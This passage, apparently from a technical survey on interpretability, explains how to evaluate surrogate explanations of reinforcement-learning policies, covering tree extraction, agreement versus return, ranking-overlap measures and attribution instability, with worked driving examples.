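The recorded states include only places where the network itself goes. If a tree brakes slightly too late, the vehicle ends up closer to the truck than the network ever let it come, and the tree has no examples to follow there. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, deals with this by repeating three steps:

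- Let the current surrogate act, and record the states it reaches.
- Ask the network which action it would have taken in each of them.
- Add these examples to the earlier ones and fit the surrogate again.

VIPER, the tree-fitting method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), builds on DAgger by giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes this weight as the value of the state minus the Q-value of the worst action. Behind the slow truck, the vehicle's scores are 3.0, 4.0 and 3.5, so the weight is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1. Close to a stationary lorry, the scores are −22 for keeping speed, 2 for braking and 1 for turning, so the weight is 2 − (−22) = 24. When VIPER resamples the data, it therefore draws the state near the lorry 24 times as often as the state behind the truck.

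According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, though not the best available for their size. VIPER weights its training data to avoid mistakes that greatly reduce return, rather than to match as many actions as possible, so a small tree may match fewer of the policy's actions in order to keep its return high. Changing the training data does little to help if a tree is the wrong kind of model for the policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees perform poorly when they cannot approximate the network well.

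Other researchers reach unfamiliar states by adding noise. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) randomly disturbed the network's actions while it balanced a pole on a cart, so the data would show how it recovered from near-failures. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues grouped the visited states into clusters, sampled new states around the cluster centres and asked the policy for its action in each. They then ran a version of DAgger that added only states where the surrogate's action was far from the policy's.

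### Agreement and return

Papers often report the surrogate's return alongside its agreement, and the two can point in opposite directions. Qian and colleagues found this for a deep Q-network that had learned LunarLander:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression matched fewer of the network's actions than the tree did but earned almost twice the tree's return, which was less than half the network's.

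An earlier version of the method produced similar reversals. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted their surrogates to a few states near the boundaries between actions, 36 in the game MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. A logistic regression agreed with the MsPacman policy in 82.9 per cent of states but performed noticeably worse than it, while a tree agreed with the RoadRunner policy in only 54.7 per cent of states but slightly outperformed it.

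Continuous actions show the same pattern. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their method, ORCAID, with ordinary decision trees and two other rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit. These are the averages over nine runs for two simulated tasks, balancing a double pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, with the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000:

| Surrogate | Pendulum, error | Pendulum, return | Hopper, error | Hopper, return |
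|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 12 | 103% | 51 | 89% |
| Cubist | 12 | 69% | 46 | 86% |
| Decision tree | 42 | 5% | 56 | 17% |
| RuleFit | 43 | 7% | 77 | 85% |

On the pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but very different returns, although Cubist's return varied widely between runs. The mismatch is clearer on the hopping robot, where RuleFit's error was more than a third larger than the decision tree's, yet its return was five times as high. Average error does not show whether mistakes happen mid-stride, where the robot can correct them, or at a moment when they make it fall.

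A difference in return can still show that a surrogate is unfaithful. If the surrogate picks the same action as the network in every state it reaches, their episodes differ only through chance events in the environment, so their expected returns are equal. A clear gap in return, in either direction, therefore proves that the two models choose different actions in some of those states. The LunarLander figures of 45.6 and 198.4 per cent are both evidence of such disagreement.

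Equal returns are much weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement on actions. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree and the network it imitated both kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. Both earned the maximum return, because the reward was 1 for every step the pole stayed up. But the network made small, smooth corrections and held the pole almost still, while the tree jumped between fixed levels of force and kept the pole swinging. An engineer who used the tree to predict motor wear under the network's control would get a badly wrong answer.

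### When close scores guarantee the same action

If a surrogate produces scores and not just actions, it is sometimes possible to prove that it agrees with the network. The earlier rule, that errors below half the network's margin cannot change the top action, also holds for the surrogate's margin, as Yan and colleagues prove. Let S be the network's scores in some state and Ŝ the surrogate's, and suppose that no score differs by more than e. Let a be the surrogate's highest-scoring action and b any other action. Then

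S(a) ≥ Ŝ(a) − e

S(b) ≤ Ŝ(b) + e.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

S(a) − S(b) ≥ Ŝ(a) − Ŝ(b) − 2e.

If the surrogate's margin is greater than 2e, the right-hand side is positive for every b, so a is also the network's highest-scoring action. The factor is 2 because the surrogate may score a too high by e and b too low by e at the same time.

Behind the slow truck, the scores might be:

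| | Keep speed | Brake | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Surrogate | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Every surrogate score is off by 0.3, so a margin above 0.6 guarantees that the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. The margin is 4.3 − 3.3 = 1.0, so both brake. Another surrogate, with scores of 3.0, 3.8 and 3.7, has a largest error of 0.2 and a margin of only 0.1, which is below the required 0.4. It still brakes, so the models can agree even when the condition fails.

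The condition is of limited use for a single state, because finding e directly requires computing both models' scores, which already show whether the actions agree. It is more useful when e is a proven limit for a whole region, such as every gap between 30 and 40 metres, because it then covers states that nobody has tested. It also distinguishes agreement that follows from close scores from agreement that may be chance. Yan and colleagues computed e for each input, and the condition held for 80 to 96 per cent of inputs, depending on the task. The condition does not apply to a tree that outputs only an action, because such a tree has no margin.

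Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the surrogate and the network agree on the top action. In the table, the network ranks turning above keeping speed, but the surrogate ranks them in the opposite order. An engineer who used the surrogate to predict what the vehicle would do if its brakes failed would wrongly expect it to keep going. The condition also applies only to total scores, which, as with reward types, do not determine their parts.

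### Rare actions

Suppose the vehicle needs to brake in 5 per cent of states and the network brakes in exactly those. An imitation that always keeps its speed agrees with the network in 95 per cent of states but misses every braking decision. Even an imitation that braked at random 5 per cent of the time, regardless of the state, would agree with the network in 90.5 per cent of states (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

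One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each action the network takes. The constant imitation then scores 100 per cent for keeping speed and 0 per cent for braking, an average of 50. Another is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement two models would reach if they chose actions independently of each other, each with its usual frequencies. For the constant imitation, this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

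A2C, one of the training methods Qian and colleagues used, produced a policy for MsPacman that took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded steps, and one for RoadRunner that took action 4 in all 278,159. The trees fitted to these policies each had a single leaf and matched the policies' actions perfectly. Qian and colleagues set these results aside as uninformative, since any surrogate would have matched.

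Unlike the imitation that never brakes, these trees accurately describe what the policy did, which was to take action 8 every time. But the description is very limited, because the records cannot show whether the policy ignores the screen altogether or would act differently in a situation that never came up.

### Small errors in long episodes

Even a low rate of disagreement adds up over an episode, because a policy makes many decisions in a row. If errors are independent, a surrogate that agrees with the network on 99 per cent of decisions has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of matching it for a whole episode of 100 steps. For 90 per cent of such episodes to match, agreement at each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent. At the LunarLander tree's 78 per cent, only about 8 per cent of 10-step stretches would match.

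Real errors are rarely independent, and the dependence can raise or lower agreement. If all the errors fall in one episode out of every 100, the other 99 match completely. But an error can also lead the surrogate into states where it makes more errors. In the worst case, it errs with probability 0.01 at each step until its first mistake, then errs at every later step. In a 100-step episode, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average, instead of 1.

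*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* gives an example from Bewley's earlier work on simulated driving. The largest decision trees chose the same action as the driving policy in more than 99.9 per cent of unseen test cases, but when the trees drove the car, medium-sized ones were about twice as good as the largest at avoiding crashes.

The test cases in such a comparison come from the states that the original policy visits, and Bewley points out that other choices are just as reasonable. Researchers could use the states that the surrogate visits when it acts, or states of special interest, such as those with a high risk of collision. Suppose a tree agrees with the network in 99.5 per cent of states where the gap to the next vehicle is over 10 metres, but only half the time when the gap is shorter. The network keeps its distance and spends 1 per cent of its time at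 short gaps. The tree brakes late and spends 20 per cent of its time there. The same tree then has two very different levels of agreement:

- On the network's states: 0.99 × 99.5 + 0.01 × 50 = 99.0 per cent.
- On the tree's own states: 0.80 × 99.5 + 0.20 × 50 = 89.6 per cent.

The first figure measures how well the tree accounts for the network's normal behavior. The second matters if the tree itself will be used to drive. Both figures leave out states that neither model reaches, such as icy roads if all the recordings were made in summer.

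Each example DAgger adds records the action the network would take in a given state. But the network would never reach some of those states by itself, and a small tree that uses its few branches on them has fewer left to explain the network's usual behaviour.

### Identical behaviour with different internals

Even if an imitation chooses the same action as the original policy in every reachable state, it may do so for different reasons. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrated this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They calculated an optimal policy for a small environment, recorded its action in every state, and trained several neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random start. A verification program then followed each network from the initial state through every state it could reach and recorded all the possible transitions. This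 record covers everything the network can do, whereas test runs would only sample its behaviour.

Some of the networks had identical maps, so they behaved identically in that environment. Gross and colleagues then ranked the input features by how strongly small changes in each affected a network's output, averaged over all states. Networks with identical behaviour could have different rankings. A single surrogate tree would agree perfectly with all of these networks, but it could not rank the features correctly for each one.

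Gross and colleagues also changed the environment after training and found that combining the networks could achieve the goal more reliably than using one alone. If the networks had still agreed on every action, the combination would have acted exactly like each of them. Their internal differences therefore led to different actions in the new conditions, which suggests that the difference in rankings was not only a side effect of the ranking method. No one could have predicted these different actions from the networks' agreement in the original conditions.

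### Explaining a policy or replacing it

The conflict between agreement and return is older than deep reinforcement learning. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described it for rules extracted from neural network classifiers. "Fidelity" was the share of test examples on which the rules agree with the network, and "accuracy" was the share that the rules classify correctly. Researchers at the time wanted rules to score well on both. Zhou objected that when the network gets an example wrong, the rules can either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so if extracted rules are more accurate than the network, raising their fidelity far enough must make them less accurate.

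Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals: replacing the network with a readable model, for which accuracy matters but fidelity does not, and understanding the network, for which fidelity matters. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable for the second goal because they do not show how the network works.

In 2020, Bewley extended the argument to policies. States do not come with a correct action, so expected return replaces accuracy. He agrees with Zhou that no compromise between the two goals makes sense, and he is right that a higher return does not make a surrogate a better explanation. But he also thinks that people who want to explain a network should not even try out the surrogate as a policy. That goes too far, because a clear gap in return exposes a disagreement that an average over the network's states can hide.

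In MsPacman, one of Qian and Zhao's trees slightly outscored the policy it imitated. If the difference was not due to chance, the tree was a better controller because it acted differently from the network, which also makes it an inaccurate account of the network. Suppose the vehicle's network brakes for shadows in 2 per cent of states, and a small tree leaves this out because the pattern is too irregular to fit. The tree agrees with the network in 98 per cent of states and drives better, but an engineer who reads it to find the network's faults will not learn that the network brakes for shadows.

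Qian and Zhao chose the MsPacman tree for their user study partly because it had outperformed the policy. Participants had to work out which action the tree would take, so the study tested whether people could read the tree, not whether reading it helped them predict the network. The later study by Qian and colleagues used the same design. It treated return as the main measure of a surrogate and agreement as a secondary one, which suits a tree that will replace the network.

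Bewley makes a related criticism of VIPER, which trains a tree on the states that the tree itself visits and then analyses the tree to prove that the policy is stable and robust. These proofs hold when the tree is in control, but Bewley doubts that they carry over to the network it imitates, which may visit different states.

ORCAID can be used to find weaknesses in a network, which fits neither of Zhou's goals neatly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reflected the conditions of some of their surrogates' rules along one or more features, then made the network follow the reflected rules wherever they applied. In a simulated swimmer, for example, a rule for a body bent one way became a rule for a body bent the other way. If the return rose significantly, the network had been making poor decisions in those states, perhaps because it had not learned that the two sides of the body are equivalent. Surrogates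 that divided all states into two regions were often enough to find such weaknesses. Such a crude surrogate may describe the network poorly, but it only has to suggest where to look, because the evidence comes from running the network with and without the reflected rule.

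## Overlap between rankings of components

The networks that Gross and colleagues compared behaved identically, yet some of them had different feature rankings. Agreement on actions therefore guarantees nothing about the order of the components, which needs a check of its own. Ranking overlap is the degree to which two orderings, or their top k members, coincide. Researchers measure it in four comparisons, and the result means something different in each:

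| Orderings compared | High overlap suggests | Low overlap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation and a reference decomposition | The order is right, if the reference is | The order is wrong, if the reference is right |
| Two explanation methods on one network | The methods agree, rightly or wrongly | One is wrong, or they answer different questions |
| Two runs of one method | The result is repeatable | The estimate is noisy, or the network has changed |
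| Actions as scored by a surrogate and by the policy | Their preferences among actions are similar | Their preferences differ |

Only a reference ranking can show that an order of components is correct, and such references are scarce. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate one for their small grid world. For training cases, the obvious way to get one is to retrain the policy without each case in turn and measure what changes. *RL-IF* (2026), which scores how much each recorded piece of experience influenced a policy, points out that removing a single record usually changes almost nothing, while two training runs differ by chance anyway. The paper instead removes random subsets of records, retrains, and correlates the change in performance with the sum of the scores in each subset. On two simulated robots, its scores did much better on this test than random scores and those from an older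 method. The test assumes that influences add up, so it could miss the importance of two records when either can replace the other.

Two runs of one method can also mean two runs on the same network or one run on each of two separately trained networks. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) examined these cases separately in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. Methods that sample altered inputs at random can give different answers for the same network. More samples reduce this noise, but some networks needed up to twelve times as many as others. Müller and colleagues also trained up to 100 classifiers per dataset that differed only in their initial weights. The classifiers' outputs were almost the same, but their explanations often differed widely. More samples cannot remove this disagreement, which may reflect a true difference between the networks.

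Comparing the order of actions does not test the components. The earlier surrogate that swapped turning and keeping speed still put two of the three pairs of actions in the same order as the network, and that count would be the same whatever the reasons behind the scores.

### The measures on one example

Suppose two methods split a braking score of 9.0 among five features, and rank the features by absolute size:

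| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to truck | +5.0 | 1 | +3.5 | 1 |
| Speed | +4.0 | 2 | +1.0 | 4 |
| Free lane | −3.0 | 3 | +2.5 | 2 |
| Wet road | +2.0 | 4 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Daylight | +1.0 | 5 | +0.5 | 5 |

Both splits are exact. With k = 3, the top lists share two features, distance and free lane, and contain four different features between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined feature, sign and rank agreement to capture what data scientists look for when they compare explanations. The other measures are older:

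| Measure | Calculation | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared members / k = 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top-k Jaccard | Shared members / members of either list = 2/4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Sign agreement | Shared members with the same sign / k = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Rank agreement | Shared members in the same position / k = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 | 0.70 | 0 |
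| Kendall correlation | (Pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs = (8 − 2)/10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| nDCG | See below | 0.97 | 0.86 |

In Spearman's formula, n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. The chance level is the average result for random orders and, for sign agreement, random signs.

The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from the evaluation of search engines and gives more weight to the top of the list. It treats one ranking as the reference. If gᵢ is the reference size of the component that the other ranking puts in position i, then

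DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

and nDCG divides this by the DCG of the reference order. With A as the reference, B's order gives sizes of 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1, so nDCG is 10.00/10.27 = 0.97. That looks excellent, but random orders average 0.86, and even the exact reverse of A's order gets 0.72.

Feature agreement, top-k Jaccard and sign agreement are barely above their chance levels. The Spearman correlation is 0.70, but 14 of the 120 possible orders of five features would give a correlation at least that high, so it is weak evidence that the rankings agree beyond chance.

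### Chance levels for longer lists

For longer lists, the chance level of the top-k measures is easy to derive. Suppose two lists each contain k of n components, chosen at random. Each member of one list has a probability of k/n of being in the other, so the lists share k × k/n members on average. For the top 30 of 500 training cases, this is

30²/500 = 1.8.

The lists then have 60 − 1.8 = 58.2 distinct members, so their Jaccard is 1.8/58.2, or about 0.03. Random lists share five or more cases about 3 per cent of the time. A Jaccard of 0.3 would be far above chance here but below chance in the five-feature example.

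This calculation assumes that every component is equally likely to reach the top. But some components may rank high in almost every state, for example because a feature varies more than the others. Two lists can then overlap heavily for reasons unrelated to the decision in question. A stricter baseline is the overlap between lists for unrelated states, or between lists for the trained network and an untrained one.

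Few papers report the chance level beside the result, though readers need it to tell whether a value is good. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports it for rankings of genes across retrained models. It measures how much each gene's percentile rank varies between runs, where 0 means perfectly stable and unrelated rankings would produce 0.278. In one set of tests, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.089 and 0.107.

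Correlation over a full ranking can also hide a complete change at the top. If the first 30 of 500 cases trade places with the next 30, the old and new top-30 lists share no members, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.997. This is a good reason to report Kendall correlation and top-k Jaccard separately, as *MCIR* (2026) does. *MCIR* also uses a version of Kendall's measure that corrects for ties, which matters when many contributions are zero.

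### Misleading overlap

Top-k overlap can be low even when two decompositions almost agree. Suppose one decomposition gives four components contributions of 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and another gives them 5.00, 3.00, 3.01 and 1.00. The total is 12.01 in both, and no contribution differs by more than 0.01. But the second and third components swap ranks, so the top-2 lists share only one of the three components that appear in either list, and their Jaccard similarity is one third instead of 1. Anyone who reports top-k overlap should also report the difference in contribution between the last component included and the first one left out.

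The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Contributions of 5.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 have the same order as the original four, so every ranking measure gives a perfect result. But they add up to only 5.06 and suggest that one component contributed almost everything.

Ranking by absolute size also discards the sign. In the first reward table, braking beat turning by 0.5, the sum of −3.0 for progress, +2.5 for collisions and +1.0 for comfort. Reversing every sign keeps the components in the same order but makes turning better by 0.5. Between the original and reversed versions, top-k Jaccard, Spearman and Kendall are all 1, but sign agreement is 0. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, give an example of two attributions with identical sizes and a Spearman correlation of 1.00, but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 between their signed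 values. Yan and colleagues sort training cases into supporters and opponents of an action, and it is safer to compare these two groups separately.

Measuring overlap separately for suppressed and amplified components can reveal a difference that a single figure would hide. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared the internal features that two training algorithms changed most in a language model. The top-k Jaccard was 0.61 for suppressed features but only 0.28 for amplified ones.

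The Jaccard index also depends on the choice of k. In the example with five features, it is 1 for k = 1, 0.33 for k = 2, 0.5 for k = 3 and 1 again for k = 4. A researcher who picked k after seeing these figures could report anything from low overlap to complete overlap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features.

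*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports how stable the signs and top rankings of 75 feature weights in a language model were when the researchers drew new samples of 2,000 prompts. Between 77 and 80 per cent of the weights kept their sign. The Jaccard index for the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, meaning that two to four of the five were the same. For the top 20, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, against a chance level of about 0.15. The direction of a feature's effect was therefore more reliable than its place near the top of the ranking.

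Finally, two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose both remove a feature by setting it to zero. A distance of zero means that the truck is touching the bumper, not that its distance is unknown, so the network brakes harder than it does for a truck 30 metres away. Both methods will therefore rank distance first and give it a large negative contribution, as if the truck were a reason not to brake. Their rankings overlap perfectly, but both give an engineer the wrong explanation of why the vehicle braked instead of driving on.

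### The disagreement problem

Interest in ranking overlap grew after Krishna and colleagues named the conflict between explanation methods the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs instead.

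The researchers then compared six methods on prediction models, not policies, using two tabular datasets, a dataset of news texts and a dataset of images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a tabular dataset with seven facts about each criminal defendant, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news texts, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were patches of the image. But when the features were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

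Some of these figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average. The negative correlations are stronger evidence of conflict.

A further 25 people, from universities and companies, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, often because of its theoretical basis or its popularity for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured fidelity. The paper's often-quoted figure of 86 per cent, for practitioners who relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

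Two methods can rank components differently and both be right. Take a score of 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. A method that reports slopes gives 2 and 1, so it ranks x₁ first. A method that multiplies each slope by its input gives 2 and 5, so it ranks x₂ first. The first method shows the effect of a small change in each input, while the second shows each input's share of the total. Krishna and colleagues found that the two methods based on slopes agreed closely with each other, as did the two that also multiply by the input, but the two groups conflicted.

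Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing feature and which input serves as the baseline. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This is a little too strong, since the user's question can settle some of those choices. But their argument does imply that low overlap is evidence of error only if both methods were meant to answer the same question with the same baseline.

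Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to make explanation methods agree, by adding a reward for correlation between two methods' attributions to the usual training objective. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent, even though LIME was not used in training. On another dataset, agreement rose while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

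Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the explanations had not become uninformative. LIME ranked at least one of these features in its top five for 9.1 per cent of inputs after consensus training, compared with 11.8 per cent after ordinary training. They acknowledge that consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable. The method also does not help explain an existing policy, because it changes the network until the explanations agree.

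### Why one ranking cannot fit every network

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that disagreement between retrained models can be unavoidable. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in network f, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: it does not contradict the order of the importance values in a network.
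- Stable: it is the same for every network that training could produce.
- Complete: it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with contributions adding up, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by the word.

The theorem has one premise: for some pair of features j and k, training can produce a network f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another network f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). The proof is short:

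1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j.
2. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for f′.
3. But k is more important in f′, so the ranking is not faithful to f′.
4. If the ranking puts k first instead, the same argument shows that it is not faithful to f.

The paper's formal definition is stricter and requires a faithful ranking to put j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f). Under it, a tie is already unfaithful, so the theorem does not need completeness. The version above matches how Caraker and colleagues treat ties in the rest of the paper.

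The premise is plausible when features are strongly correlated (collinear). Suppose a radar and a camera measure the gap to the truck equally well. For any network that relies mostly on the radar, there is an equally good one that relies mostly on the camera. If the training method has no built-in bias toward either sensor, each retraining is equally likely to rank either one first.

However, correlation makes the order of two features unstable only if they are also similarly important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. Age was about three times as important as the length of credit history, so retraining never changed their order. Correlation is not strictly necessary, because the proof requires only two networks with opposite orders. For example, no stable, complete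 ranking could be faithful to all the networks that Gross and colleagues compared.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 models made of many small decision trees, changing only the random seed, and examined every pair of features with a positive or negative correlation stronger than 0.5. They called a pair unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10 per cent) ranked the two features in the opposite order to the majority. Seventy-one datasets had correlated pairs, and 52 (68 per cent of all 77) had at least one unstable pair.

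They describe 68 per cent as a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But the survey can also overestimate instability. A pair that truly flips in only 5 per cent of models has about an 8 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset has 30 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90 per cent. This may partly explain why 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features were found unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the rest.

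A smaller experiment on neural networks separates the effect of retraining from noise in the explanation method. The networks used 30 measurements of breast tumours as features, which gives 435 pairs. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs were unstable. When the researchers instead explained one fixed network 20 times, only 47 pairs were unstable, and using more samples reduced this to 18. The order of two tumour-size measurements flipped in 40 per cent of the retrained networks but never in the fixed one.

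That last result also shows the theorem's limit. Sorting the importance values of a single network gives a ranking that is complete and faithful to it, and Caraker and colleagues say that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. An engineer who wants to know what the policy in a particular vehicle relies on does not need that ranking to hold for undeployed policies. The instability becomes a problem when the engineer retrains the policy and keeps the old explanation, or treats the ranking as a fact about driving in general.

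This theorem also uses "faithful" in a weaker sense than elsewhere. It requires the ranking to respect the importance values φ, which a ranking can do perfectly even when the attribution method is wrong and those values misrepresent the network.

### Averaging over retrained networks

The remedy Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M models with different seeds, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when two averages are too close to separate. To decide this, they divide the average difference in importance by its standard error:

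Z = |average difference| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between models. If Z is below 1.96, the two features are tied.

On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated features changed order from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. Some pairs need far more models. The two measurements of tumour size, this time in tree models, still changed order 30 per cent of the time with 25. The paper reports no changes with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so they were probably averaging the same set each time. By their formula, reducing the rate to 5 per cent would take about 120 models.

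An average over retrained policies may not explain the one policy in use. Suppose the radar contributes 4 and the camera 1 in half of the retrained policies, and the reverse in the other half. Both sensors average 2.5, so they tie in the ranking, although none of these policies uses them equally. If the deployed policy relies on the radar, an engineer who sees the tie may conclude that the camera can take over when the radar fails, which could be disastrous.

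The same difficulty arises with credit decisions. In a simulation with 25 models, the main reason given to 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants would have depended on which model the lender used. Averaging gave each applicant a stable reason, but that reason may not be the one that mattered most in the model that rejected them.

Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. The average explains what training on the data tends to produce, but for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting that model's own values, with a warning that the ranking may change after retraining. This seems the right choice for a policy. Averages over policies are also harder to interpret, because retrained policies may visit different states and choose different actions. An average contribution to braking could combine policies that brake behind the truck with others that would have changed lanes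 much earlier.

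## A decomposition into training cases put through every check

A decomposition can do well on one check and badly on another. In July 2026, Yan and colleagues applied several checks to their method of splitting a network's decisions into training cases. They measured reconstruction, action agreement and ranking overlap on small networks, and also tried removing cases. The results ranged from an almost perfect match to no clear effect.

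### Decisions from remembered cases

The method takes its form from an economic theory of how people decide. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing an uncertain choice judge each option by how well it turned out in similar situations. In an example from their later book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a couple hiring a nanny ask each candidate for references. Each reference describes a past case, and the couple give more weight to references from families like their own.

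The value of an option a in the present problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone chose a. Here q is the past problem, r is the result, u(r) is how good or bad the result was, and s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems, from 0 to 1. If a driver remembers braking in two situations, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 and results worth 3 and −1, the value of braking is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.5. Unlike probabilities, the similarities need not add up to 1.

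Case-based decision theory is about people, and *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure its quantities from people's choices. Applying the theory to a neural network raises two difficulties.

The first is that similarities cannot be negative in the basic theory. According to the book, this may be too strict. If Sarah knows that she and Jim always disagree about films, Jim's enjoyment of a film is a reason for her to avoid it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, extended the theory to similarities between pairs of problems and acts, and these similarities can be any real number.

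The second difficulty is that the theory scores each option using only the cases in which someone chose it, whereas Yan and colleagues need the return of every action in every case. The book also allows hypothetical cases, so someone who took one road to the airport and heard that the other was closed can count the closed road as a failure. But the records of a policy in use normally contain only the return that followed the action it took, so someone would have to estimate the returns of the other actions.

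### From a linear fit to a sum over cases

Yan and colleagues start from the last hidden layer, the final list of numbers that the network computes before its action scores. Call this list φ(x) for an input x. For each action a, they look for weights vₐ that predict the training returns from these numbers, by minimising

Σᵢ [vₐ·φ(xᵢ) − rᵢ(a)]² + λ‖vₐ‖²,

where rᵢ(a) is the return of action a in training case i. The second term keeps the weights small, and in the experiments λ is only 0.00001. This is ridge regression, and its solution is

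vₐ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) rᵢ(a), with M = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + λI.

The matrix M depends on the hidden layer but not on the returns. Multiplying the solution by φ(x) therefore gives a fitted score that is a weighted sum of training returns:

Q̂(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), with αᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(xᵢ).

The weight αᵢ(x) is the same for every action, so subtracting the score of action b splits the margin too:

Q̂(x, a) − Q̂(x, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) [rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)].

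Each term is the contribution of one training case. The formula resembles the one for remembered cases, with α in place of similarity and the return in place of u(r).

As an example, suppose the vehicle's last hidden layer has two features and there are three training cases. In the present state the features are (0.8, 0). With λ = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, M⁻¹φ(x) is (0.3, −0.1), and the weights follow from multiplying this by each case's features:

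| Case | Hidden features | Weight | Return for braking | Return for turning | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 × 2 = +0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.1 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 × (−1) = +0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |

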